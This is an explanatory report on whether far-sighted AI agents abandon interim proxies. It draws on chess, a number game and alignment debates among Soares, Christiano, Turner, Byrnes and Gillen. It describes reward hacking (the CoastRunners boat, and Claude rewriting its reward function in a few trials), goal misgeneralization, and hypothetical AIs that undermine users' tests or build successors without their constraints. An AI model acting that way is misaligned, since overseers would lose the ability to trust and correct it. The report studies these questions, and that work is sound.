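# Do long-horizon optimisers abandon interim proxies for distant objectives?

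## What terminal goals, rules of thumb and interim proxies are

An agent with a distant aim rarely measures its progress against that aim directly. A firm that hopes to last for decades watches quarterly sales, and a chess player who wants to win counts the pieces on the board. These measures are interim proxies, near-term quantities that usually correlate with success at a later objective. AI researchers disagree about what an agent does with its proxies as it plans further ahead, particularly whether it abandons them when they conflict with its final goal.

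Richard Réti, playing White against Savielly Tartakower in Vienna in 1910, moved his queen to a square where the black king could take it. By the usual count, a pawn is worth one point, a knight or bishop three, a rook five and a queen nine. White was already a knight behind. The king had no other legal move, so it took the queen, and White's balance fell from minus three to minus twelve. Réti then moved a bishop so that the bishop and the rook behind it both gave check. A king in double check has to move, and this one had two squares available. SparkChess' *Richard Reti vs. Saviely Tartakower* shows mate by the rook on one and by the bishop on the other. Tartakower resigned before the mate, according to an April 1910 newspaper column cited by the chess historian Edward Winter. A player who looks one move ahead, at the queen's move and the king's reply, sees only a loss of nine points and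 has to look three moves ahead to see the checkmate.

Winning is the terminal goal in this example, meaning that the agent wants it for its own sake. Keeping the queen is an instrumental goal, which an agent has only because it helps to bring about something else. Which goals count as terminal depends partly on who is classifying them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) contrasts a hedonist, for whom happiness may be the ultimate goal, with a deontologist, who may rank obedience to a moral law above happiness. Réti and Tartakower were playing for ten crowns, so the win may have been a means for Réti himself, although winning is the highest goal within the game.

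In this report, a machine "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This is the behaviourist sense Nate Soares uses in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), and it makes no claim about feelings or inner states.

"Don't give up your queen for nothing" is a rule of thumb, or heuristic, which a player uses to choose a move without working out the consequences in the case at hand. The material count behind the rule is an interim proxy, because it is only a measurement. Players need both because working out the consequences takes so much calculation. If each side has thirty legal moves at every turn, three moves by each make 729 million sequences. Réti's combination was easy to calculate only because Black had one legal reply to the first move and two to the second.

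Look-ahead, or search, means choosing an action by working through possible future moves and their results. Search usually has to stop before the game ends, so a program needs a way to judge the positions where it stops. A value function does this by estimating how much final success an agent can expect from a given state. The material count is a crude value function. A policy is the rule, often a neural network, that maps a situation to an action. It can work without search, as when a strong player glances at a board and moves at once.

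The horizon is how far ahead an agent's objective or planning reaches, in steps or in time. Designers commonly set the objective's reach with a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a win on the third move counts for 81 per cent of a win on the first, and a win on the fiftieth counts for less than 1 per cent. With γ at 0.99, a win on the fiftieth move counts for 61 per cent of a win on the first.

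An agent's objective and its planning can extend different distances into the future, and overlooking this causes much of the confusion about "long-horizon" agents. Giving an agent a distant objective doesn't by itself enable it to foresee distant results. A chess program rewarded only for winning, with no discounting, has an objective that extends to the end of the game. If it searches one move deep and then counts pieces, it will still decline Réti's sacrifice. Deeper search would correct the error, and so would a better value function, since a perfect one would rate the position after the king captures the sacrificed piece as won for White.

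### Why instrumental value depends on what follows

English uses the same verb for "I want to save my sister's life" and "I want to give my sister penicillin". In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) separates the two with a toy decision system. Outcomes have utility, which is 1 if the sister lives and 0 if she dies. Actions have only expected utility, which is the sum of the possible outcomes' utilities, each weighted by its probability given the action. If she survives with probability 0.9 when she gets penicillin and 0.3 when she doesn't, the two actions have expected utilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and the drug is worth the difference, 0.6. If the beliefs about penicillin's effect were reversed, the drug would be worth minus 0.6, but the utility of her living would still be 1.

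Yudkowsky's other example shows why instrumental values can't be added together. Someone who wants chocolate from the supermarket needs their car keys, an open car door, a seat in the car and a drive of a mile. Suppose the chocolate is worth ten units and every step is necessary. Each of the four steps is then worth ten, because losing any one of them loses the chocolate. Adding them gives forty, which counts the same ten units four times. Terminal value belongs to an event taken by itself, so the value of the chocolate can be added to that of a separate pleasure tomorrow without double-counting. If the radio then reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, all four steps become worthless.

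A material count in chess adds up the values of the pieces as though each piece's value were independent of the other pieces and of the position. It works because extra pieces lead to wins in so many ways that a player can usually ignore which one will occur. Yudkowsky traces instrumental value to regularities like this. If a state B tends to lead to C however the agent reached B, a planner can save effort by aiming at B first. The stored value of B is then a shortcut in a calculation, and it fails when B doesn't lead to C.

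*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts the dependence formally. Let h be the history so far, M a model of how the world responds, and U a number assigned to each whole course of events up to a stated horizon. The value of a policy π is the expected value of U when the agent follows π from h:

V_M(π | h) = E[U | h], with the expectation taken under M and π.

To compare actions a and b, suppose the agent takes one or the other and then follows the same continuation rule. Action a is better if its V is higher. In Réti's position, let U be 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. The queen move has a value of 1 if the continuation rule includes the bishop check. If White forgets the check, the same move is a blunder that leaves White twelve points down. The move's value therefore depends on White's later moves as well as Black's.

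The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) illustrates the same dependence with Professor Procrastinate, an example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. Procrastinate ought to review a book and must first accept the commission, but if he accepts, he is very unlikely to write the review. Accepting is a necessary means and may still be a poor choice. The encyclopedia also has a case about chains of means. Kenny needs a loaf and a cake for a display on Marie Antoinette. Baking a giant loaf is one way of baking a loaf, but it leaves no flour for the cake. Each link in his reasoning looks sound when he checks it only against the next one. An agent that follows a proxy for a proxy runs the same risk.

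### Three places a proxy can sit

So far, the proxy has been part of the agent's beliefs about cause and effect. It can also be part of the agent's terminal goals, or lie outside the agent, in the signal its designers used to train it.

Even terminal goals and rules of thumb are hard to distinguish by observing behaviour. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. From that choice alone, the assistant can't tell whether she likes vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health, in which case it should look for a healthier ice cream.

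The same ambiguity is one way proxies get into training signals. In a common method, people compare short stretches of behaviour, and an algorithm fits a reward function to their choices, assuming that each choice reflects only the rewards within the stretches. Marklund and colleagues point out that people also choose based on what they expect to happen next. When a stretch wins the comparison because it ends in a promising position, the algorithm assigns reward to the position itself, so the reward function treats as an end something the person valued as a means.

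A racing game shows all three places. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company's researchers trained on CoastRunners, a boat race in which players score by hitting targets along the route and get nothing directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20 per cent higher than human players on average without finishing the race.

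In this case there is certainly a proxy in the reward, because the designers wanted the boat to finish the race but trained it on points. DeepMind (2020) treats the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward given on the way to a result to make learning easier. The circling doesn't show what the boat learned from training, because boats that had learned at least three different things would all circle in that lagoon.

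The first boat's terminal goal is points. With a perfect forecast of the race, it would keep circling, probably more efficiently. The second boat's terminal goal is to finish, but its value function mistakenly treats a rising score as a sign that the finish is near. If its look-ahead reached far enough to show the race going unfinished, it would return to the course. For the third boat, points were only in the training signal, which strengthened a policy of turning whenever a target is close. The boat neither has points as a goal nor uses them to forecast anything. It has no foresight to extend, so the designers would have to change the signal and retrain it, or add a planner that can overrule the policy.

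Language models raise the same difficulty with higher stakes. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* compares an AI that wants reward, an AI that collects reward to gain influence for some later purpose, and an AI that wants various things that happened to earn reward, such as pleasing the user. If each is good enough at its task, all three behave alike in training but differently once circumstances change. This theoretical argument about what training selects for doesn't settle which of the three any existing model resembles, but it does mean that good behaviour in training is weak evidence for any one of them.

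### Three meanings of "abandon"

When Réti gave up his queen, he overrode the proxy of counting pieces, acting against it in one case because he looked ahead and saw a better result. Nothing suggests that he stopped counting pieces in his next game. Most reports of a program "ignoring material" describe this kind of override, and a single sacrifice can't show that the program has abandoned the proxy.

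Ceasing to use a proxy is a stronger change, in which the agent no longer uses the measure at all when it chooses. A chess program with a complete table of results for endings with few pieces doesn't need to count material in those endings, because it can look up who wins. To show that an agent has stopped using a proxy, an experimenter would have to vary the proxy while holding the prospects of final success fixed, and find that the agent's choices stay the same.

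To stop valuing a proxy is to stop wanting it for its own sake, so only an agent that once held the proxy as a terminal goal can do so. A chess player who sacrifices a queen has not stopped valuing it in this sense if the queen was only ever a means to winning. An agent can also override a terminal goal, even when the loss is great, and still value it. Yudkowsky imagines that saving his sister with penicillin would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. He would withhold the penicillin and weep. Her life would matter to him as much as before, but saving the Earth would matter more.

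When a proxy persists, the reason is ambiguous too. A player with a certain win who keeps stopping to capture pieces that no longer matter may be acting out of habit, or may have come to like capturing pieces. New situations help to distinguish the two, because a habit tends to lapse without its usual cues, whereas an agent that values something will look for new ways to get it.

There are three positions on how a longer horizon affects proxies. The first is that an agent that plans far enough ahead gives up a proxy once it foresees that the proxy no longer serves the goal. The second is that proxies learned in training persist, either as habits that planning fails to correct or as things the agent now wants for their own sake. The third, which Barak and Edelman (2022) defend in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, is that the world becomes unpredictable beyond some point in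 the future, so planning further ahead has too little benefit to displace short-term measures.

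## The case that far-sighted agents give up proxies that stop serving the goal

The first position starts from what an agent needs in order to reach a distant target at all. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued the point in November 2023 against people who thought language models had shown that capable AI needn't want very much. The models of that year were bad at long tasks such as novel engineering projects, and little in their behaviour looked like wanting. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* treats these as more or less the same fact. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

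1. A long task requires an agent to steer a large, partly hidden world into a particular state that is hard to reach.
2. Such a world keeps producing obstacles that nobody foresaw, so a fixed list of steps won't do.
3. An agent that took up a new target at every obstacle wouldn't reliably reach the one it started with.
4. An agent that does reliably succeed must therefore keep finding new routes to the same target.
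5. Such an agent wants its target, in the behaviourist sense.

It follows that agents which do well at long tasks will want things, and that their wants will be more consistent the more their success depends on revising long plans. Soares treats wanting as a matter of degree. Chess programs already did it to some degree in 2023, since a program that wins whatever moves its opponent makes is steering the board towards checkmate.

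Soares had defended the claim about fixed plans in an earlier comment, arguing that a biologist who tried to write out a whole research programme in advance would need a follow-up for every possible result of every experiment, including results that would change how biologists think about the subject. It takes far less work to do each experiment and then think about the result. Even in chess, no program can produce a complete set of instructions before the first move, so programs have to evaluate each new position as it arises.

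Soares doesn't discuss proxies directly, but the argument extends easily to them. If the firm that hopes to last for decades can raise this quarter's sales only by selling goods that will ruin its name, a manager who keeps returning to the aim of survival will accept a poor quarter. A manager who pursues sales anyway has drifted to a different goal. This argument supports overriding a proxy when it conflicts with the goal, but not abandoning it altogether. The manager who aims at survival will probably keep watching sales in ordinary quarters, when sales and survival go together.

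Soares also claims, with less argument, that the target an agent keeps returning to need not be the one its designers trained it on. It is more likely to be a mix of things that correlated with success in training, much as human wants correlated with genetic fitness. If so, a far-sighted agent would give up whatever fails to serve its own target but keep the target itself, even if its designers consider it a proxy.

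### A number game

In *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth works out what an agent loses by trusting a measure that no longer leads to its goal. A cache is a store of answers that a program has already calculated. In Wentworth's game, a player holds a whole number between 0 and 99 and has ten turns to change it. At each turn the player picks one of four operations:

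- double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone;
- add 2;
- subtract 1;
- halve the number if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd.

An operation that would take the number outside the range does nothing. Every number has a score, and only the final number counts.

A two-turn version can be worked out by hand. The player starts at 23, and each number's score is the number itself. The obvious interim proxy is the current number. It favours tripling, which takes 23 to 70, over adding 2, which gives 25. To check whether tripling is the best first move, the player has to work back from the end.

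| First move from 23 | Number after it | Best last move | Final number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double if divisible by 5 (no effect) | 23 | Triple and add 1 | 70 |
| Add 2 | 25 | Triple and add 1 | 76 |
| Subtract 1 | 22 | Add 2 | 24 |
| Triple and add 1 | 70 | Add 2 | 72 |

In the two-turn game, adding 2 first is best, although it leaves the player 45 points behind at the halfway mark. Following the proxy by tripling first loses 4 points in that game and 16 in a five-turn game, because each turn spent adding 2 raises the final number by six if it comes before the tripling and by two if it comes after. With five turns, a player who adds 2 four times and then triples ends on 94, while a player who triples first and then keeps adding 2 ends on 78.

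The general rule needs a little notation. Let V(s, t) be the best final score a player can still reach from number s at turn t. Let U(s) be the score of s as a final number, T the end of the game, and f_a(s) the number that operation a makes out of s. Then:

V(s, T) = U(s)

V(s, t) = max over a of V(f_a(s), t + 1)

The second line is the Bellman equation for a game with no payoff along the way. A number is worth as much as the best number the player can turn it into next. In the table, the value of 23 with two turns left is 76, the largest of 70, 76, 24 and 72. The player's goal, U, appears only in the first line. The second line is true whatever the player wants at the end, so Wentworth calls it a property of the environment.

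A player who has stored these values can move each turn to the neighbouring number with the highest value, without searching any further. Four choices at each of ten turns make 1,048,576 sequences, while the full game has only 1,100 combinations of number and turn to store. For problems too big for any table, programmers can train a neural network to estimate the values.

Suppose something corrupts the table, so that the stored value of 70 with one turn left is 90 instead of 72. At 23 the player compares stored values of 70, 76, 24 and 90. It goes to 70, which has the stored value of 90, and then can't do better than 72. Its goal hasn't changed, but it now behaves exactly like a player who follows the proxy. An error that only raised the stored value of 22 from 24 to 60 would have done no damage, because the player would still have gone to 25, which has a stored value of 76.

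A single check can find the mistake. From 70, the player can end on 70, 72, 69 or 35, and the largest of these is 72, not 90. The check doesn't require inspecting the rest of the table or knowing how the wrong value got in. Wentworth compares this to a stored Fibonacci sequence in which 3 and 5 are followed by 11. But the check has to be made in the right place. If the player calculated the value of 23 after the corruption, it would store 90 there too, and the equation would hold between 23 and 70. Every earlier number that leads to 70 could pick up the error in this way and still pass its own check.

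Wentworth thinks people store values in roughly this way. Someone who hears that broccoli is healthy comes to value broccoli. The same person may hear that spreading some message is terribly important and start spreading it, although this serves nothing they ultimately want. An agent that traced the consequences would correct the stored value and stop using the old estimate, without changing its terminal goals.

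### What the equation assumes

All of this depends on the agent caring only about the final state. If moves can carry payoffs of their own, the equation becomes:

V(s, t) = max over a of [r(s, a, t) + V(f_a(s), t + 1)]

Here r is the payoff for taking operation a at number s on turn t. If the player gets 18 points for any move it makes from 70 with one turn left, the stored value of 90 is correct, because it equals 18 plus 72. Going to 70 is then the best first move. In the comments on *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, Wentworth shows that any set of stored values is correct for some set of short-term payoffs. Working backwards from the last turn, one can choose payoffs that make up the difference between each stored value and the best value that follows it. Someone who watches the player go to 70 therefore can't tell whether it has a bad estimate or wants to be at 70.

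*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), Wentworth's follow-up, covers the case with no payoffs before the final state. The agent always knows what state it is in, and each action has one certain result. Some policies in this setting can't be optimal for any goal about the final state except the trivial one, in which every final state is equally good. One example is always staying put when the agent could move to any state at any time. If staying in state A is optimal, A must be at least as good as B, and if staying in B is optimal, B must be at least as good as A. The same holds for every other pair, so all the states must be equally good. According to the theorem, a policy fits only the trivial goal exactly when its inconsistent choices link all the final states together in this way.

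The result also has an approximate form, which is more useful for real agents. If an agent always comes within some small amount ε of the best achievable value, it can be inconsistent only between options whose values differ by about ε or less. A very good planner can therefore keep many proxies, but only if they only slightly reduce the value it achieves.

Wentworth says the proof is "completely destroy[ed]" if the agent is unsure what state it is in, because it can no longer attach a value to each earlier state and may have reasons to store information for later. This makes the theorem hard to combine with Soares's argument, in which the world is large, surprising and partly hidden. Wentworth expects the lesson about distant goals to hold in such a world too, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

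People also dispute what theorems of this kind can prove. *There are no coherence theorems* examines the older results cited to show that a rational agent must maximise expected utility. It argues that none of them states that an agent which fails to do so is liable to choose strategies that are worse by its own standards. Wentworth's theorem starts from values on final states, so it doesn't need that step. A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* objected that this assumes most of what a coherence theorem is supposed to prove. A reply in the same discussion defended the assumption on the grounds that a system able to make and carry out long-term plans must behave roughly as if it were maximising something far away. But that is Soares's claim, so using the theorem to support it would be circular.

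### Does skill at long tasks imply wanting?

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, denied the claim in the comments on Soares's essay. He argued that a system can be good at working out which action would produce the most X without wanting X. This can be tested by asking the same system about Y. If it plans just as well for Y, its aims come from the prompt, and whoever writes the prompt can change them. In 2023, language-model agents prompted to achieve a result could already suggest ways round obstacles. Christiano thought Soares had conflated this weak sense of wanting with a stronger one, in which an AI has aims that its users can't control and will undermine the users' tests to protect those aims.

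One reader replied with Soares's point that if nobody can write the plan out in advance, a reasoner has to keep running and steering, even if it is called a question-answerer. The response was that a user can ask again whenever something happens. Another commenter described training an AI on a six-month project by having a person review an hour of its work at a time and rate how well its actions seem to serve the project. The AI would learn to do what the reviewer rates highly. The project might still succeed, much as a short-sighted employee can be useful to a manager with a long-term plan.

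This is the most serious counterexample to the idea that long-horizon optimisers abandon proxies. The system as a whole completes a long task, but the AI inside it follows a near-term measure, the reviewer's rating, and never gives it up. If the reviewer mistakes busywork for progress, the AI has no reason to correct the mistake. The commenter granted that short reviews might make such a system perform much worse, but thought it unclear how much worse.

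A defender of Soares replied that an agent which wants what its prompt tells it to want still wants something. Soares had claimed that skill at long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting, and hadn't said that the wants would be hidden or uncontrollable. Whether people will be able to see and adjust them is a separate question, and both sides thought that heavy use of reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, could change the answer.

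Part of the first position needs only the weak sense of wanting. An agent that reliably secures a distant result has to override interim measures that would mislead it, whether the goal came from a prompt or from its own values. The weak sense doesn't cover the AI with the hourly reviewer, because in that case the person has the foresight.

Alex Turner, another AI alignment researcher, asked Soares for falsifiable predictions and offered some. Turner expected AI to manage tasks such as writing books with foreshadowing without any general goal that carried over between situations. Most of the apparent agency would come from surrounding software that prompted the model to plan, criticise, execute and review. Turner gave a 70 per cent chance that by 1 December 2025 AI-written novels would win at least half of blind comparisons with novels picked at random from an American bookstore and, if they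 did, an 85 per cent chance that systems about as "tool-like" as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could do it. A commenter objected that the whole disagreement was about what counted as "tool-like", which nobody knew how to measure. Turner suggested polling researchers on how much a system seemed to want things. Without an agreed measure of this kind, no result about novels could have decided between the two views.

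Some evidence links adaptability to success at long tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) reports that scores on a simple adaptability test based on developmental psychology correlated at 0.95 with performance on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. That fits Soares's claim that an agent succeeds by finding new routes when the old ones fail. It is also consistent with Christiano's view, because his retargetable question-answerer could do well on both tests.

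In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen describes moving towards Soares's side. Gillen had believed that a language model would probably stay safe after a little extra training, because it would remain a simulator of text without goals of its own. Gillen now thinks this left out the condition that the system be superhumanly useful, and argues that useful superhuman abilities involve goal-directedness because the algorithm must have some model of why certain actions lead to certain future outcomes. This is a good reason to expect powerful systems to look ahead, which lets an agent see that a proxy has failed, but a weaker reason to expect them to do so in pursuit of one fixed goal.

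### Wanting a distant result and something else as well

A capable agent that wants a distant result may also want other things, as Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, points out in a comment on *Coherence of Caches and Agents*. He describes Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually and also wants always to act with honour and integrity. Bob can plan his finances years ahead and still refuse to cheat a creditor. He values honesty for its own sake, not as a proxy for solvency, so he has no reason to drop it if he finds that it slows his repayments.

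*Consequentialism & corrigibility* (Byrnes, 2021) distinguishes preferences about how things end up from preferences about what happens along the way, using an example of Yudkowsky's. A restaurant customer pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back, and so on. The customer is wasting money if they care which pizza they end up eating, but not if they enjoy making the waiter run to the kitchen. The swaps are self-defeating only if the customer's preferences are about how things stand afterwards.

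Byrnes then sketches an AI with both kinds of preference. It scores each possible plan on how well it fits the idea that there will ultimately be lots of paperclips and on how well it fits the idea that humans will remain in control. It combines the scores, perhaps as a weighted average, and picks a plan that does well on both. Because the AI wants humans to remain in control, it can't accept a plan to take over now and hand power back later, however good the outcome. It could accept that plan if it only wanted humans to end up in control.

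In the number game, a longer horizon can lead an agent like this to give up a proxy it still values. Suppose the player values a visit to 70 as much as ten points at the end. In the three-turn game, going to 70 first gives 74 plus 10, which beats the 82 available by adding 2 twice and then tripling. In the four-turn game, the player skips 70 because the patient route reaches 88, while the route through 70 is worth only 86, including the ten points for the visit. The player values the visit as much as before, but making it now means giving up 12 points instead of 8. If a visit to 70 were worth a hundred points, no length of game would change the player's choice.

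A far-sighted agent with preferences about both the final state and the steps towards it may keep its near-term commitments or override them, depending on how much weight it gives them. The two kinds of preference can also overlap, because if the final state includes a record of every number the player has visited, wanting to visit 70 is a preference about the final state.

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes answers three arguments that concern for distant outcomes will win out anyway. The first is that AIs that care only about the distant future will outcompete the rest. Byrnes had conceded in 2021 that an AI which cares only about future paperclips will make more of them than one that also cares about human control. But he expects a single AI to become powerful enough to prevent any rival from appearing, and thinks an AI with mixed preferences could become that powerful, since humans have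 mixed preferences and still invented rocket engines. This reply depends heavily on the forecast of a single dominant AI. If many AIs go on competing, those held back by scruples could keep losing to the others. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that developers don't need to build AI with long-term motivations that they would be happy to see optimised extremely hard. This applies most to systems of intermediate ability.

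Another argument is that an AI reflecting on its own preferences would let its concern for outcomes override its other preferences. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong or at least overstated, and attributes it to a misleading picture in which the AI obeys a rule grudgingly while looking for loopholes. By contrast, a person who sincerely wants to be a good friend uses their intelligence to be one.

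Gillen disagreed in the comments on *Foom & Doom 2*, arguing that any planner with a constraint and some other goals will look for clever ways to satisfy all of them, which other people call loopholes. Someone who is disgusted by picking up insects may be happy to have another person do it, or to build a machine that does. Similarly, an AI that is averse to committing murder itself needn't give that aversion to the successor it builds, whereas an AI that wants more people to be alive will build a successor that wants this too. Near-term commitments could then disappear from one generation of AI to the next, even if no single agent stopped valuing them.

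Byrnes answered that some preferences are about the present and still pass to successors, such as wanting the world to keep a certain property continuously. Gillen agreed that such goals would be stable. Like Byrnes, Gillen expected advanced AI to have preferences about both the present and the distant future, and knew of nobody who had argued that rational agents care only about the distant future.

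Byrnes concedes most to the argument that training selects for high reward, and that in the limit the systems that earn the most may be those that pursue reward explicitly and care about nothing else. Byrnes considers this a real danger for brain-like AI trained with the reward functions standard in practice, and hopes that a different kind, closer to whatever gives people compassion and respect for norms, could avoid it. Christiano's alternative to Soares's view also emphasises training. In this account, a system that earns high reward in many different situations is likely to want reward, or something that has consistently accompanied it. Christiano expects this tendency to grow with competence in general, rather than with competence at long tasks in particular.

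## The case that learned proxies persist as habits or as values

Natural selection favours genes whose carriers leave more descendants, but few people set out to leave as many as they can. People want food, sex and status, which tended to lead to surviving children in ancestral conditions. Couples who foresee a pregnancy and the years of childcare after it can use contraception to have sex without conceiving. People who expect learned proxies to persist start from cases like this, in which selection or training instils the proxy itself and better planning then helps the agent get it.

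Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) uses taste as an example. Fifty thousand years ago, a liking for sugar and fat led people to the scarcest foods they needed. In rich countries calories are now plentiful and often harmful, yet the liking remains. Nobody deliberately trying to spread their genes would eat a cookie unless they were starving. Yudkowsky traces a chain from wanting chocolate to planning to get some, eating it, gaining weight, getting fewer dates and having fewer children. The person in this chain plans in order to satisfy the taste. Yudkowsky would like someone to redesign either chocolate or human biochemistry, which would take a lot of foresight and would leave the taste for chocolate in place.

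A couple using contraception never had the goal of spreading their genes, so they haven't abandoned it. Yudkowsky compares evolved traits to a Phillips screwdriver, which doesn't reshape itself when its owner meets a flat-head screw, because the purpose of turning screws was in the designer's mind and not in the tool. Taste buds had no designer, and we inherited them from ancestors who liked sugar and reproduced.

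Selection produced proxies partly because it works slowly. Ainslie (2024), who studies addiction and self-control, argues that behavioural goals must therefore rest on patterns of reward, which can guide a choice within one lifetime. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the change from simple animals with fixed behaviours, such as growing towards light, to animals that have drives like hunger and work out for themselves how to satisfy them. A drive also has to be for something the animal can recognise. Stone-age people, for example, could recognise food but had no concept of genetic fitness.

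The analogy between evolution and AI training is loose. Selection acts on genes, which build a brain that learns for decades, whereas a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's own connections. Training therefore has many more chances to correct a proxy. Whether it does so depends on what the reward signal alters inside the agent.

### What reward strengthens

Turner argued in 2022 that trained agents generally do not end up pursuing reward. Suppose someone goes for pizza with friends and the taste triggers reward in the brain. Credit assignment, the process that links a reward to whatever led to it, makes the preceding thoughts and decisions more likely in similar situations. The person might have thought that it would be fun to see friends, or that the pizza shop was nearby. Few of these thoughts were about reward, so the person mostly becomes keener on friends and pizza. If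 the person had gone out thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, they would have become a little keener on reward itself.

Turner also imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever the robot does to recognise rubbish and pick it up. Eventually the robot can foresee that if it pressed the button itself, the reward would reinforce button-pressing until it stopped clearing up rubbish. If it now wants rubbish in bins, it has a reason to leave the button alone and so keep the goal it learned.

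A common objection is that training selects for agents that get high reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes with reward. If the target is the only red object in every training room, an agent that pursues reward, one that pursues the target and one that pursues red objects can all score equally well. A network may still learn some of these goals more easily than others.

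Turner and Quintin Pope developed this idea into a theory of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes values as "shards", influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. When a person sees a friend smile, the resulting reward strengthens the thoughts that preceded it, such as deciding to meet or to tell a joke. A shard may begin as little more than a habit. If it later affects the person's planning, so that they turn down a job in another city to stay near the friend, it behaves more like a value.

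Some mathematical results seem to contradict Turner. The value iteration algorithm fills in a table like the one in Wentworth's number game by passing each state's value back to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world gave enormous reward, enough passes would send the agent across the world to take it. But guarantees that a learning agent will reach the best policy usually require it to try everything, and an agent that did so in the real world would soon destroy itself. People, for example, can avoid addiction partly by never trying addictive drugs.

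The scope of Turner's claim is still in dispute. The writer gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, and *When is reward ever the optimization target* asks for proofs or experiments showing which ones. Turner's argument was mainly about methods that adjust a policy directly, without a planner that predicts reward. Turner suggested that whether an agent pursues reward might depend mainly on how much of its computation is search when it acts. If so, a planner that scores each imagined future by its predicted reward could come to pursue reward when a trained policy would not.

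Turner has since withdrawn a 2022 argument that an agent would learn to care about its tasks before it knew what reward was, as people come to value friends before they learn about the brain. Language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022 but still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously, citing an Anthropic experiment in which Claude rewrote its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

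### Agents that learned the wrong goal

The best-known demonstration that training can instil a proxy is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns reward for collecting a coin. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This happened much less often when they had placed the coin at random in as few as 2 per cent of the training levels.

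Another of their experiments bears more directly on the distinction between means and ends. An agent in a maze earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were more chests than keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. In mazes with more keys than chests, the agent went on collecting keys it had no use for.

Neither agent necessarily valued its proxy. The CoinRun agent was a policy without a planner, and its tendency to keep moving right may have been a habit, like that of the third boat in the racing example, which turned towards any nearby target. An experimenter could test whether the key collector valued keys by seeing if it worked out a way to get them that it had never used in training. The experiments do show that an agent's skills can carry over to a new situation even when the intended goal does not.

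Later work has concentrated on finding training levels where the proxy and the goal diverge. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, studied methods that look for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. In their grid worlds, agents trained with these methods were less prone to pursue the proxy than agents trained on randomly drawn levels, though the methods didn't always work. The agents got better at the intended task because their training changed, not because they looked further ahead and reasoned their way out of the proxy.

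### When other strategies depend on a proxy

A proxy can also persist because it has become hard to replace. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, compares human values to the genes for chlorophyll in plants. These genes rarely change because chlorophyll came early and so much now depends on it that replacing it would break too many other things. Other genes seem to evolve to support them, which makes chlorophyll look like a terminal goal. On Ngo's account, people start with some early values and develop strategies for achieving them. These strategies become entrenched and lead to further strategies, which also become entrenched. One can then describe a goal by how strongly it influences other goals and how easily it could be replaced, without deciding whether it is really terminal.

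Once a firm has tied bonuses, budgets and promotions to quarterly sales, a manager who foresees that the figure will be a poor guide this year may still find dropping it too disruptive. Planning further ahead could make the problem worse, because a longer plan has more steps that depend on the measure.

Commenters on this account objected that plenty of people do a job for years without coming to love it, and that people sometimes love an activity the first time they try it, before it has served any purpose. Another commenter asked why an agent should need new goals when it can plan directly from the old ones. Ngo answered that creating a goal is like hiring an employee, who will inevitably influence the company's culture to some degree. A critic who liked the comparison with companies pointed out that founders would presumably stop such drift if they could do so without giving anything up.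 This suggests that hardening is a limitation of present minds, which a more capable planner might overcome.

Changing an agent's beliefs, as in Yudkowsky's penicillin example, won't always show whether an entrenched strategy has become a goal in itself. The agent might keep the strategy after learning that it no longer helps, either because it has come to like the strategy or because changing it would take a lot of effort.

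### Whether training leads to a single goal

In 2022, the blogger nostalgebraist asked why so many writers on AI risk expected advanced AI to have one terminal goal that nothing inside the system could change. *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* calls this a wrapper structure, because the goal surrounds abilities such as planning or chess and determines when the system uses them. Minds built this way later became known as wrapper-minds. People have very general abilities without this structure, and they often welcome changes in their goals. Nostalgebraist later described a person who loves spaceships at eight, astronautical engineering at eighteen and the theory of spin glasses, a subject in physics, at thirty. A wrapper-mind with the same abilities at thirty would use them to pursue its childhood idea of a spaceship.

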